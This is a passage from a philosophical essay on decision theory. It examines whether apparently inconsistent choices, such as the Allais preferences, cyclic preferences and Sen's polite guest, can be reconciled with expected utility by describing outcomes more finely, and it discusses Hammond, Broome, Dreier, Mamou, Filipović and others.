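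A similar problem arises in moral philosophy when people try to recast other moral theories as versions of the view that an act is right if its outcome is best. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep his own promise. But if everyone has to rank outcomes the same way, one broken promise seems better than two. Philosophers usually get round this by letting Abe rank the outcomes differently from a bystander. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) instead includes agent neutrality, which requires the same ranking for everyone, among the conditions a theory must meet. He shows that some moral theories then can't be recast, even though he counts the whole world as the outcome of an act. Similarly, requiring a single ranking for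 all dates rules out present bias, which a separate ranking for each date would allow.

The agent can end up with 10 or with 15, but not with "10, judged at date 0". If we include the date of evaluation in every outcome anyway, the agent never ranks the same outcomes twice, so it satisfies dynamic consistency whatever it prefers.

If we describe outcomes this finely, we also lose the idea of carrying out a plan. To say that the agent abandoned its plan at date 1, we have to treat the 10 it takes then as the same 10 it ranked lower at date 0. A sophisticated chooser has to do the same when it predicts its later choice and judges at date 0 how bad that choice would be. We can't explain what makes a chooser naive, sophisticated or resolute without treating the two 10s as the same, but if we do, the two rankings conflict again.

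Some philosophers wouldn't mind giving up dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, Doody sets out the view that being rational means doing what makes most sense from your present perspective. What you cared about last week isn't part of that perspective, so rationality can't require you to stick to it. But anyone who accepts this view can reject dynamic consistency, and so doesn't need to put dates into outcomes to satisfy it.

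## Does Hammond's argument for expected utility depend on how consequences are described?

So far we have described outcomes more finely to make sense of choices that looked inconsistent. In 1988 Hammond instead used decision trees to prove that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. His theorem applies to whatever outcomes the theorist starts with, which he calls "consequences", and he insisted that they should include everything relevant to the decision. If that includes regret and forgone options, it isn't obvious which choices the theorem still rules out.

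### Three conditions on behaviour

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument for a rule that names the acceptable options at every choice point of every tree. The rule always names at least one option and may name several. Every path ends in a consequence from a fixed list, the consequence domain. The rule has to meet three conditions:

1. It covers every logically possible finite tree whose paths end in consequences from the domain.
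2. It recommends the same thing at a choice point whether we treat what remains as part of the original tree or as a tree in its own right.
3. If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences attainable, it leads to the same lotteries in both, however differently the trees are shaped.

Hammond defends the first condition by saying that a complete theory should handle any problem, even an entirely hypothetical one. He calls the second "almost tautological", because an agent who has reached a choice point faces only what remains of the tree. The third is his version of the idea that only consequences matter.

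Together, the conditions imply that the agent's choices follow a single complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. To get expected utility, Hammond adds continuity, the requirement that a tiny change in the probabilities shouldn't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Continuity excludes an agent who always picks the lottery with the highest chance of the best consequence, however small the advantage, and looks at the second-best consequence only to break ties.

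Completeness follows easily because the rule has to select something at every choice point. An agent who can't compare two options and picks one arbitrarily therefore looks the same as an agent who thinks them equally good. Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related point in a comment on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026), an online summary of the theorem drafted by an AI model. DiGiovanni's point is that the theorem shows we can represent the agent's behaviour with a complete ranking, but not whether the agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates.

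### How independence follows

Sen's polite guest takes the medium piece of cake from a plate of three. Suppose she instead first takes or refuses the large piece and, if she refuses it, then chooses between the small and medium ones. She can still end up with any of the three, so by Hammond's third condition she must again end up with the medium piece. By the second condition, she must also take the medium piece from a plate that only ever held the small and medium ones, but she takes the small one. As long as the consequences are just pieces of cake, she violates Hammond's conditions, and Alex's cycle of computers violates them in the same way.

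The argument for independence needs a tree with a chance event. Let p, q and r be lotteries, and suppose the agent would choose p over q. With probability a, the tree leads to a choice between p and q. Otherwise, the agent receives r.

- By the second condition, the agent takes p if it gets to choose, because what remains is an ordinary choice between p and q.
- Its behaviour in the whole tree therefore yields a·p + (1 − a)·r, although it could have had a·q + (1 − a)·r.
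- In another tree, the agent chooses directly between these two mixtures at the start. The same lotteries are attainable, so by the third condition it must choose a·p + (1 − a)·r here too.

This is the independence axiom. If a is 0.11, p is 100 million francs for sure, q is the gamble on 500 million, and r is either 100 million or nothing, we get the earlier argument against the Allais preferences.

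### What "consequentialism" and "consistency" mean

Different authors use "consequentialism" for different conditions in this argument. Hammond uses it for the third condition and calls the second "consistency". Machina and Hill use it for the second, as do Bradley and Stefánsson in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. We have been calling the second condition separability and will keep that name. We will call the third the attainability condition.

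Etchart-Vincent's *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (2002) in effect splits the attainability condition into plan reduction and dynamic consistency. Under plan reduction, only a plan's overall lottery matters. She tests dynamic consistency by comparing what the agent does in the tree with what it would do if it had to make all its choices before any chance event. In her version of the theorem, if an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and satisfies separability and plan reduction, it is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence.

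In the second Allais tree, the naive and sophisticated choosers violate the attainability condition, because they end up with a lottery they would have turned down in a direct choice. The resolute chooser satisfies that condition but violates separability. An agent could also give up plan reduction, though Etchart-Vincent warns that this makes probabilities in trees awkward to calculate.

### Putting everything relevant into the consequences

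Hammond answers many objections by including more in the consequences. If an agent made a resolution earlier and thinks keeping it matters, Hammond says the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent honoured it. Grilo's summary also lists regret, sunk costs and even the decision process as things to include if they ought to affect the decision. The resolute chooser then no longer violates separability, because gambling as announced has different consequences from gambling without having announced it.

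Sen argued that even if we count broken rights and the value of actions among the consequences, there may still be a gap between judging an act by its consequences and judging it by duties that take consequences into account. Hammond replies that we can close any gap by widening the domain of consequences again. He accepts the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that this makes consequentialism a tautology, and says that it has meaning only once we specify a domain. He would rather people argued about what belongs in the domain than about whether only consequences matter.

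Describing consequences more finely is a reasonable way to defend a view about what matters. It is harder to reconcile with Hammond's theorem, because the proof needs the same consequences to appear in decision trees of different shapes.

### Trees that can't exist

The first condition lets us put the consequence "nothing, after refusing a sure fortune" at the end of any path, including one on which nobody offered the agent a fortune. Hammond accepts hypothetical trees, but this tree is contradictory. If we exclude such trees, we may be unable to complete the last step in deriving independence.

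This happens in the second Allais tree. If the agent draws a white ball, turns down 100 million, gambles and loses, its outcome is "nothing after refusing a sure fortune". If it draws an orange ball, its outcome is simply "nothing". The last step of the proof needs another tree in which the agent chooses between the same lotteries before the draw. But an agent who chooses the risky lottery before the draw refuses only an 11 per cent chance of a fortune. It can't end up with "nothing after refusing a sure fortune", so the tree the proof needs doesn't exist.

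Some made-up utilities show what this permits. Give 500 million a utility of 1.2, 100 million a utility of 1, plain nothing a utility of 0, and nothing after refusing a sure fortune a utility of −5. The expected utilities are then:

| Choice | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of lotteries, chosen before the draw | 1 | 0.96 |
| Second pair of lotteries, chosen before the draw | 0.11 | 0.12 |
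| Either tree, after a white ball | 1 | 0.64 |

This agent has the Allais preferences when it chooses between lotteries directly. In the second tree, it plans from the start to take the sure money, because planning to gamble is worth only 0.07 once we count the chance of refusing a fortune and then losing. It never changes its mind, and it maximises expected utility throughout. It also doesn't break the attainability condition, because the tree and the direct choice offer different lotteries.

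If the consequences were only sums of money, Hammond's theorem would rule out this agent's choices, but it doesn't rule them out when the consequences are described more finely. We also can't use the theorem to show that every agent must maximise expected utility over the finer consequences, because some of the decision trees the proof needs are missing.

If each consequence describes the whole tree, Hammond's proof fails. No two trees then share any consequences, so the attainability condition never applies. We also can't treat what remains of a tree as a tree in its own right, since its consequences would describe branches that it doesn't have. Separability therefore never applies either, and any rule meets Hammond's conditions.

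A defender of the theorem could reply that some details are easier to move between trees than others. An agent could feel a pang of regret because of a false memory of refusing a fortune. If only the feeling matters, we can put "nothing, with a pang of regret" at the end of almost any path, and the proof works again. The theorem still won't rule out the Allais preferences over money, though, because the pang has its own utility. And if what matters is actually having refused a fortune, kept a promise or followed a fair procedure, we can't put that outcome on a path where it didn't happen. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) still assumes an unrestricted domain of finite trees.

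### Machina's mother

Machina's reply to the argument from separability includes an example about a fair procedure. A mother has one treat to give to either Abigail or Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. This preference violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good results to be just as good as either.

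Suppose the mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If separability is right, Benjamin is right, because she now has the same options as before the toss. She would also have the same reason to toss again after every later toss. Machina expects her to tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

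Machina thinks that anyone who applies separability to an agent with nonseparable preferences has missed what is unusual about those preferences. Benjamin has used up his chance of winning, but that chance still matters to what the agent should do now. Machina treats the Allais agent's risk of an orange ball in the same way.

We could make the mother consistent by distinguishing "Abigail gets the treat because she won the toss" from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". But Hammond's first condition would then require a tree with no coin toss in which Abigail gets the treat because she won the toss.

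Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that redescription can't reconcile the mother with consequentialism because she must break one of two principles. The first is that an agent's choices shouldn't depend on things that are irrelevant to her own values, and the second is that she should look only to the future. If all the mother values is that one of the children gets the treat, the coin is irrelevant. If she also values how they get it, she has to look back at the first toss when she refuses a second one.

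He concludes that consequentialism can't allow descriptions of outcomes that mention fairness. But he doesn't think this makes the mother irrational. His two principles would also stop an agent from considering guilt, disappointment and regret, so he rejects them as requirements of rationality.

It is less clear that the mother has to look back in any objectionable way. When she decides, she can still honour the toss, and doing so would be a future act even though we can't describe it without mentioning the past. Similarly, repaying a debt has a future result that we can describe only by mentioning an earlier loan. If Verbeek's second principle rules out such descriptions, it restricts what consequences may include, which is the question Hammond wanted people to argue about.

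### What a lost chance is worth

Bradley and Stefánsson try to show that the mother's preference is rational and leads to no inconsistency over time. They suppose that a chance of something can be valuable in itself, and that a half chance is worth more than half as much as the thing. If a half chance of the treat is worth 0.6 treats, for example, two half chances are worth 1.2, so giving each child a half chance is better than giving one child the treat for certain.

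This also explains why she shouldn't toss again. If she tosses a second time whenever Benjamin loses, he has a three-quarters chance overall and Abigail has only a quarter, which undoes the equality she wanted from the first toss.

Their main test is harder because keeping to the toss has a drawback. A decision-maker can give a good to person R, or toss a coin to decide whether B or G gets it. If she tosses, whoever receives the good will bear a small burden. She prefers to toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, only one person can have the good, and R would benefit more from it than the winner would.

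A naive chooser tosses the coin and then gives the good to R. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and gives the good to R at the start. Bradley and Stefánsson think that both are mistaken. The toss gave B and G something of value, which remains when one of them loses, and giving the good to R would destroy it. A decision-maker who understands this expects to honour the toss, and then does so because it is still the best option.

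If we describe the consequences only by who gets how much, the agent breaks separability, because a past benefit affects her choice. If we also include each person's chances, she satisfies it, at least formally. Bradley and Stefánsson add that we must then describe the outcomes just as finely when she makes all her choices at once. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues more generally that if an agent values some uncertain prospects in their own right, its behaviour in dynamic choices can't show that those attitudes are irrational.

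It seems odd, however, to say that giving the good to R destroys a chance that B and G have already had. Perhaps they had a real chance only if the decision-maker was going to honour the toss. That is a good reason to be the kind of person who honours coin tosses, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to honour this one if she sincerely meant to when she tossed and now has second thoughts.

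Bradley and Stefánsson say that people successfully use coin tosses to be fair all the time. But in an experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the option with fair chances beforehand and then switch to the option with the fairer result after learning how the chances had turned out. The researchers consider whether these people are inconsistent over time or aren't judging their options by consequences alone.

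Bradley and Stefánsson also don't think that every earlier chance should count later. They discuss an urn based on Daniel Ellsberg's, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know red has a one-third chance. If green also wins either bet, many switch to black, because they know black and green together have a two-thirds chance.

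Suppose the agent learns before betting that the ball isn't green. The chance of red could then be anything from one-third to one, and the chance of black anything from zero to two-thirds. The agent faces the same choice whether or not green would have won, just as the Allais agent does after a white ball.

This time, Bradley and Stefánsson reject plan reduction, because an agent who will learn something before betting is in a different position from one who must bet now. They don't recommend sticking to the earlier plan, because the agent wanted a known chance and no longer has one after getting the new information.

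So Machina needs to say more than that an agent has borne a risk. The mother can say what her children got from the first toss, but the Allais agent would have to explain what it got from the risk of drawing an orange ball, and why it would lose this by taking the sure 100 million.

### Two kinds of consequentialism in games

Perea follows Hammond in saying that consequences should include everything the decision-maker may care about. He then distinguishes two ways a player in a game might care only about consequences.

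On the preference-based version, the player's ranking of two strategies depends only on the lotteries over consequences that the strategies would produce, given the player's beliefs about the other players. On the utility-based version, each consequence has a utility and the player ranks strategies by expected utility. The utility-based version implies the preference-based one, but not the other way round. Only the preference-based version holds in the three-player example from the previous section, where no utilities for histories W, X, Y and Z could fit the player's rankings.

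Perea proves that, when the consequences are complete histories, the two versions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone can see all past choices, or if there are only two players and both remember what they did and knew. The proof assumes that the player's rankings already fit some expected utility calculation over combinations of strategies, and that no strategy is weakly dominated (never better than another strategy and sometimes worse). Hammond doesn't need special conditions on the game because he can bring in any tree that helps the proof, whereas Perea has to work with the strategies that one game provides.

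The difference between the two versions matters most when consequences are described very finely. In the argument with Barbara, suppose we count every combination of what you do and what she would have done as a separate consequence. Two lotteries over these consequences can be the same only if your strategy and beliefs are the same in both cases. The preference-based version therefore allows any ranking.

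The utility-based version still rules something out. Suppose you would slam the door if you were almost sure that Barbara would have shouted, and also if you were almost sure that she wouldn't have, but would leave quietly if you had no idea. Let x be how much better it is to slam the door if she would have shouted, and y how much better it is if she wouldn't have. Either number can be negative. If you think the probability of shouting is p, the expected advantage of slamming the door is

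p·x + (1 − p)·y.

This changes linearly as p goes from 0 to 1, so it can't go from positive to negative and back to positive. No utilities for these consequences can therefore explain your preferences, even though the consequences include everything that you and Barbara would have done. To explain your preferences, we would also have to include your beliefs about Barbara in the consequences.

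## Which differences between outcomes should count?

If consistency is to rule anything out, a theorist has to limit the details that can go into an outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak sorts the main proposals into three principles, which Baccelli and Mongin set out and compare. Each gives a different condition for treating two outcomes as distinct:

- Broome requires a difference that makes it rational to prefer one outcome to the other.
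- A principle that Buchak finds in James Dreier's work requires the agent to actually prefer one to the other.
- A principle that she finds in Philip Pettit's work requires the outcomes to differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

Broome's principle lets a theorist overrule the agent about which differences matter. The other two leave that to the agent.

### Broome's justifiers

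Broome calls a difference of the right kind a justifier, and he holds that a fact about an outcome can be a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. If it really would be cowardly for Maurice to turn down mountaineering and stay at home, then staying at home is worse when he has turned down mountaineering, and we may count that as a separate outcome.

We can apply this idea in two ways. We can merge any outcomes that don't differ in a justifier, or we can keep them separate and say that rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Broome regards these as essentially the same condition, and Herb's shares show why. Herb's finely described ranking was

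Fiat (against Renault) > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat (against Volkswagen).

Suppose a Fiat share is equally good whichever share he turned down to buy it. Then he is irrational whether we merge the two Fiat outcomes or keep them separate. If we merge them, his original cycle comes back. If we keep them separate, he has to be indifferent between them, but transitivity implies that he prefers the first to the second.

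### The argument against the Humean

Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or set of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some sets of preferences are irrational. Some of these sets violate a consistency condition such as transitivity. Others involve means and ends. For example, if you prefer the result of A to the result of B, and don't otherwise care which you do, it is irrational to prefer doing B to doing A.

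Broome argues that the moderate Humean can't use transitivity to constrain preferences. If Herb must be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes, then preferring one of them would be irrational, but a Humean can't call a single preference irrational on its own. Merging the outcomes doesn't help, because we may merge them only if it would be irrational to prefer either one to the other. So the Humean has to let agents distinguish outcomes however they like.

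Suppose Maurice distinguishes every holiday by its alternative. Three holidays offered two at a time give six outcomes, such as "home (against Rome)" and "Rome (against home)". These outcomes form fifteen pairs, but Maurice can only ever choose between the members of three of them. Transitivity needs two preferences that share an outcome, and these three pairs have no outcomes in common. Broome calls preferences between things an agent could choose between "practical" preferences, and concludes that a Humean must allow any pattern of them. Transitivity still constrains how Maurice ranks the other twelve pairs, but he can never act on those rankings.

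We might also wonder what having such a preference would mean. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common among economists, on which you prefer A to B if you would choose A given a choice between them. Maurice can't have a choice between mountaineering and "home (against Rome)", so we can't use this definition to work out which he prefers. Broome admits that the definition needs some repair even in ordinary cases, because someone who is indifferent between two options still picks one. For the same reason, we can't tell just by watching an agent choose whether it has met a requirement of indifference.

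### Problems with justifiers

Broome's principle is only as clear as the idea of a justifier, and Bermúdez notes that it soon becomes unclear which facts qualify. In Filipović's version of the example, Maurice would feel silly, rather than cowardly, if he turned down the mountains and stayed at home. Filipović argues that trying to determine whether this feeling is a justifier is circular. We need to know whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, but we can't tell without already knowing whether Maurice can rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different.

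Filipović suspects that Broome would say no, because Broome holds that comparing an outcome with an alternative can bring new considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. But in *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome also says that fun is good for you in itself, and that kayaking may be better for you than climbing because it thrills you more. If a thrill makes a holiday better, feeling silly presumably makes it worse. Then Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen should count too, at least if it is strong enough to make him miserable. To count Maurice's feelings but not Herb's, Broome would need what Filipović calls a list of rationally allowed feelings.

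Such a principle also might not help anyone decide what to do. According to a review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez argues that a decision theory about which outcomes are objectively better can't guide action, because we can't use the betterness relation in practical reasoning. Filipović asks what Maurice would gain by obeying a rule that requires him to ignore something he cares about.

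In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz objects to merging two outcomes even when we are sure that preferring one to the other is irrational. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but an agent prefers x and pays a little to get it. If we merge x and y, her utility function gives them the same value, so she seems to be wasting money. Schwarz thinks that her desire is irrational but that she is doing exactly what she should, given what she wants.

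This is a good objection to merging outcomes, but not to the requirement of indifference, under which the fault also lies in the preference and not the choice. Schwarz wants no substantive limits on redescription. He accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, and he thinks it should, since we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. He takes the theory to describe how goals, beliefs and behaviour fit together, not which goals are reasonable. Someone with this view could accept Broome's conclusion, but they could no longer use the theory to call Herb irrational.

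Baccelli and Mongin find an ambiguity in the phrase "makes it rational". On a thin reading, a preference is rational if it fits the agent's other desires and beliefs, while on a thick reading those desires and beliefs must also be justified. To defend Sen's polite guest on the thin reading, we need only check that a rule of politeness would lead to both of her choices of cake. On the thick reading, we must also ask whether politeness was called for, and perhaps what justifies it as a social institution. They think decision theory is mostly concerned with thin rationality.

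But a thin version of Broome's principle is open to an objection from Dreier. We can nearly always invent an unusual preference that would make sense of someone's choices, but that doesn't show the person has it. If the guest took the small piece because she wasn't paying attention, the fact that a polite person would also have taken it doesn't justify her choice.

### Asking what the agent would prefer

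Dreier proposes finding out what the agent actually prefers. In *Rational preference*, he writes that Humeanism has "very strong attractions" and tries to save it by taking seriously preferences that nobody could act on.

In the finer ranking, Maurice prefers "home without cowardice" to mountaineering. He can't act on that preference, but Dreier thinks he can imagine being able to turn down the mountains and stay at home without being a coward. If he would then stay at home, his preferences are transitive. If he would still go mountaineering, cowardice can't explain his cycle and his preferences really are intransitive. They would also be intransitive if he had never noticed that they went in a circle, or had noticed but didn't care how the options were paired.

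Filipović points out a precedent for using preferences like these. In Savage's version of expected utility theory, agents must rank "constant acts", which lead to the same outcome whatever happens, even though hardly anyone gets to choose such an act in real life.

Dreier's test is not vacuous, since people who lack the extra preferences it requires would fail. But Herb may well pass. He thinks Fiat is a good buy when the alternative is Renault, so he would plausibly also rank "Fiat (against Renault)" above Volkswagen. If that seems too odd, we can stipulate that he has all the preferences he needs. Filipović objects that Herb's choices look no less circular once we add these preferences. Perhaps a Humean can accept this. If Herb cares which share he turned down, and ranks everything accordingly, a Humean has no grounds for telling him to care about something else. So Dreier can't rule out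 people whose extra preferences are silly.

In a 2020 reply to Broome and Dreier, Mamou argues that the test also picks out the wrong people. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves to ski, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Yet she would choose mountaineering over "home (against Rome)", so she fails the test that Maurice passed.

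Another character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she does prefer "home (against Rome)" to mountaineering, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick. She passes because she has the preference Dreier asks about, but that preference isn't what makes sense of her cycle. Mamou concludes that an agent can be rational without this preference, and that having it doesn't justify the cycle.

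Mauricette fails only because we asked her about the wrong holiday. Cowardice gave Maurice two ways of staying at home, but homesickness gives Mauricette two ways of being in Rome. Her ranking is

Rome (against mountaineering) > mountaineering > home > Rome (against home).

We should therefore ask whether she would choose Rome over home if she could go there without feeling homesick, and she may well say yes. Mamou anticipates that Dreier could test every extra preference this way, but replies that agents would then have to check a great many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. He also thinks it unfair that Maurice bears the burden of proof, rather than whoever accuses him of inconsistency.

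Baccelli and Mongin raise a more practical difficulty. To use Dreier's principle, we have to know both that the agent can distinguish the outcomes as we do and that it ranks them as we suppose. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a guest may know which piece of cake is the polite one and not care. Asking people may work for cake and tea, but it is less likely to work for the Allais choices, where someone may say that they would have regretted the gamble without having any view about whether "nothing with regret" is a separate outcome.

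They still think Dreier's principle is the best of Buchak's three, but they would use Broome's instead when asking the agent is impractical or unnecessary. For example, if a woman turns down tea after her host mentions cocaine, we can guess why without asking her.

### Properties, and everything the agent cares about

Pettit thinks that people want outcomes because of their properties. Suppose John would enjoy going to the cinema tonight, but his mother was hoping to spend the evening with him. Going out is attractive because of the film and unattractive because it would disappoint her. If we know only how he ranks the evening as a whole, we don't know why he ranks it that way. Pettit concludes that decision theory can't stand alone, because it starts from an agent's attitudes to outcomes, and we need our everyday understanding of people to determine which outcomes are the same.

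Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this gives us a separate principle. The properties an agent wants are its reasons for preferring some outcomes to others, so distinguishing outcomes by those properties should give the same result as distinguishing them by the agent's preferences.

Distinguishing outcomes by their properties doesn't rule out Herb's preferences either, since one property of the Fiat share is that he bought it instead of Volkswagen. Filipović shows that Herb can easily get round a rule that ignores properties that only mention the alternative. Herb could say that Fiat is an Italian firm and that Italian shares will do badly against German ones because Germany dominated Italy in the Second World War. Fiat is Italian whatever the alternatives are, though Herb only cares about this when the alternative is German.

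Mamou proposes a different way to save the Humean, arguing that we can apply the axioms only to a description that already contains everything the agent cares about. Savage seems to have assumed something similar, since he wanted the possible states of the world to describe everything relevant. If Maurice cares about cowardice, we should have included it from the beginning, and if he doesn't, he can't add it later to excuse his cycle. At most one of his two descriptions can be complete, but decision theory doesn't determine which.

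On this account, Broome asked the Humean a question that decision theory doesn't answer. A Humean says that only consistency matters once we have a description, but can accept that another theory limits which descriptions we may use. Mamou wants to keep the two theories separate so that we can tell bad reasoning from a bad description.

Mamou illustrates this with a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. The numbers are the same, so people seem inconsistent. Mamou points out that these choices are inconsistent only if "saved" and "not dead" mean the same thing to the people choosing.

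He also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a roughly described outcome is an average of the values of the more detailed outcomes it covers, weighted by their probabilities. For Maurice,

V(home) = P(coward | home) × V(home as a coward) + P(not a coward | home) × V(home without cowardice).

If the alternative to staying home is Rome, the probability of being a coward is 0, and if it is mountaineering, the probability is 1. "Home" therefore has a higher value when the alternative is Rome than when it is mountaineering, which explains the cycle. Jeffrey's theory shows how the two descriptions fit together, but we still had to decide that cowardice was worth putting into the formula.

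Filipović replies that Herb cares a great deal about what he turned down, so a complete description of his options will include it. Mamou could add rules about what makes a description acceptable. If those rules respect whatever the agent finds relevant, Herb will satisfy them. If they don't, the argument depends entirely on the rules, and the appeal to relevance adds nothing. Mamou admits that the argument against Humeans might succeed at this earlier stage, when we decide what to put into the description. Filipović adds that defenders of transitivity lose their money-pump arguments if outcomes are described finely.

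Any rule that lets the agent decide which differences count faces the same difficulty. An agent's interests determine how it ranks outcomes. If they also determine what counts as an outcome, the agent can split any outcome that would otherwise appear in two places in the ranking. It can easily find a relevant difference, because it must have had some reason for ranking the outcome differently.

### Is avoiding a contradiction enough?

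Baccelli and Mongin think, for three reasons, that most redescriptions would be unsatisfactory even if we agreed on a principle that allowed them.

- They are often incomplete. People who defend the Allais choices add regret to the outcome in which the agent gambles and gets nothing. But an agent who takes the safe 100 million may also feel regret on learning that the gamble would have paid 500 million. Once we add regret wherever it belongs, we can't tell which choices follow until we know how strong each regret is.
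- They satisfy the axioms only vacuously. Baccelli and Mongin want an axiom to explain the puzzling choice. Given the guest's choice from the larger plate, for example, property α (the condition her choices seemed to violate) should imply her choice from the smaller one.
- They are cut off from the rest of decision theory. Theorists have developed detailed models of regret and of choices that depend on the menu, but people who redescribe outcomes tend to deal with one example at a time and ignore these models.

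Their remedy is to work out each redescription as a proper theory and see whether it still succeeds. For the polite guest, they use Bossert and Suzumura's model of choice under a social norm. In this model, a function f picks out the options that the norm forbids in each set S. The agent may choose only from what is left:

C(S) must be part of S − f(S).

Baccelli and Mongin then adapt property α to fit the model. If every option permitted in S is also permitted in a second set T, and the agent chooses y from T, then it must also choose y from S, provided that y is permitted there. The guest's norm forbids the largest piece:

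| Plate | Forbidden | Permitted | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | Large | Small, medium | Medium |
| Small, medium | Medium | Small | Small |

Baccelli and Mongin credit the model with being a complete theory with links to other work on choice. But the adapted condition still doesn't apply to her second choice, because the norm forbids the medium piece on the smaller plate.

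The model can still rule out some inconsistent choices by polite people, even though it doesn't constrain choices across Sen's two plates. Suppose a plate holds a small, a medium, a large and a huge piece, and a guest who follows the norm takes the large one. If we then remove the medium piece, the norm still permits the small and large pieces, so the condition requires her to take the large one again. Politeness wouldn't justify taking the small one instead.

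Bossert models the invitation to tea separately, treating an option as the set of outcomes it might lead to. When the host offers only tea, going might mean tea in a house with or without cocaine. Once he mentions cocaine, going can only mean tea in a house with cocaine. The guest can therefore consistently prefer the uncertain invitation to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. But the uncertain invitation is no longer among her options after he mentions cocaine, so property α again holds only vacuously.

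Property α may not have to explain these choices. To show that the woman who stays at home isn't irrational, we only need to show that she learned something. Baccelli and Mongin's demand makes more sense if someone cites her as a success for the theory, since her choices can't support a condition that doesn't apply to them.

Schwarz also denies that redescription is ad hoc. Every model needs a definition of outcomes, and he sees no reason to start with material goods and treat everything else as a redescription. We could define an outcome from the start as a complete possible world, or as a specification of everything that matters to the agent. In his view, the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists use "utility" for the value people place on goods, because they want to predict what people will buy. Many philosophers use it for everything people ultimately care about, and so don't expect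 it to predict anything by itself.

### Keeping the outcomes coarse

Filipović thinks the search for a good limit on which differences count will fail. If we let agents decide, we allow too much. If we overrule them, we need a theory of what they may reasonably care about, and that theory will depend on the situation. For instance, whether Maurice would be a coward depends partly on what people around him regard as cowardly. Two agents could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet only one would be rational, because they lived in different places. Transitivity might still hold everywhere, but only because we had moved all the exceptions into the rules for describing outcomes.

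He would rather state the exceptions openly. He proposes that we describe an outcome by what the agent can choose, exchange and end up with, whatever the alternatives were. Staying at home is then the same outcome for Maurice whatever he turned down. Cowardice can be one of his reasons for choosing, but it doesn't create another outcome. Maurice's preferences are then both intransitive and reasonable, and we should conclude that rationality doesn't require transitivity in every situation.

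Several established theories make the norms of choice depend on the situation. Herbert Simon argued that agents can optimise only under certain conditions and should otherwise settle for an option that is good enough. Gerd Gigerenzer judges a decision rule by how accurate, frugal and efficient it is in a particular environment. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he could take the first one he is offered, and his cyclic preferences would never cause him trouble.

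However, this avoids the cycle by ignoring Maurice's preferences. If the first offer is mountaineering and the second is Rome, he goes mountaineering, although he would rather go to Rome. Filipović describes his proposal as only a brief draft and leaves open which rules suit which situations. Until someone specifies this, we can't say whether Herb is irrational or has found another domain in which transitivity fails. Filipović could reply that Herb only wants a higher return and we can judge Herb's rule by how much money it makes.

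It is also unclear what his proposal implies for plans. It excludes the options an agent passed up from the description of an outcome, but it allows other facts about the past. Filipović accepts Dreier's example that 100 stolen dollars are a different outcome from 100 dollars received as a gift, because you can end up with either one whatever else was on offer. An agent in the second Allais tree might likewise say that 100 million francs taken after announcing that it would gamble are a different outcome from the same sum taken without that announcement. If we accept this, the resolute chooser can still say that keeping to the plan leads to a different outcome from breaking it. Rejecting it requires a reason to count theft, but not the breaking of a plan, as part of the outcome.

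## Can regret and attitudes to risk be written into outcomes?

Most redescriptions of the Allais choices add a feeling, usually regret, to one of the outcomes. Economists have built theories of regret and disappointment, with formulas for when each feeling occurs and how much it matters. We can use these theories to check whether adding the feeling explains the choices.

### The zero on ball 11

Number the balls in the urn so that balls 1 to 11 are white and balls 12 to 100 are orange. The agent now picks a gamble before the draw. The gambles pay, in millions of francs:

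| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Savage's sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore any part of the table where two gambles pay the same. Safe 1 and Risky 1 both pay 100 on balls 12 to 100. If we change that payoff to 0 in both, we get Safe 2 and Risky 2. So an agent who prefers Safe 1 to Risky 1 must also prefer Safe 2 to Risky 2. The Allais agent violates the principle because they have the first preference but not the second.

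Baccelli and Mongin point out that Allais was attacking the independence axiom, which is stronger than the sure-thing principle. Rescuing the principle wouldn't be enough to rescue the axiom. But most philosophers discuss the paradox using this table, so we will too.

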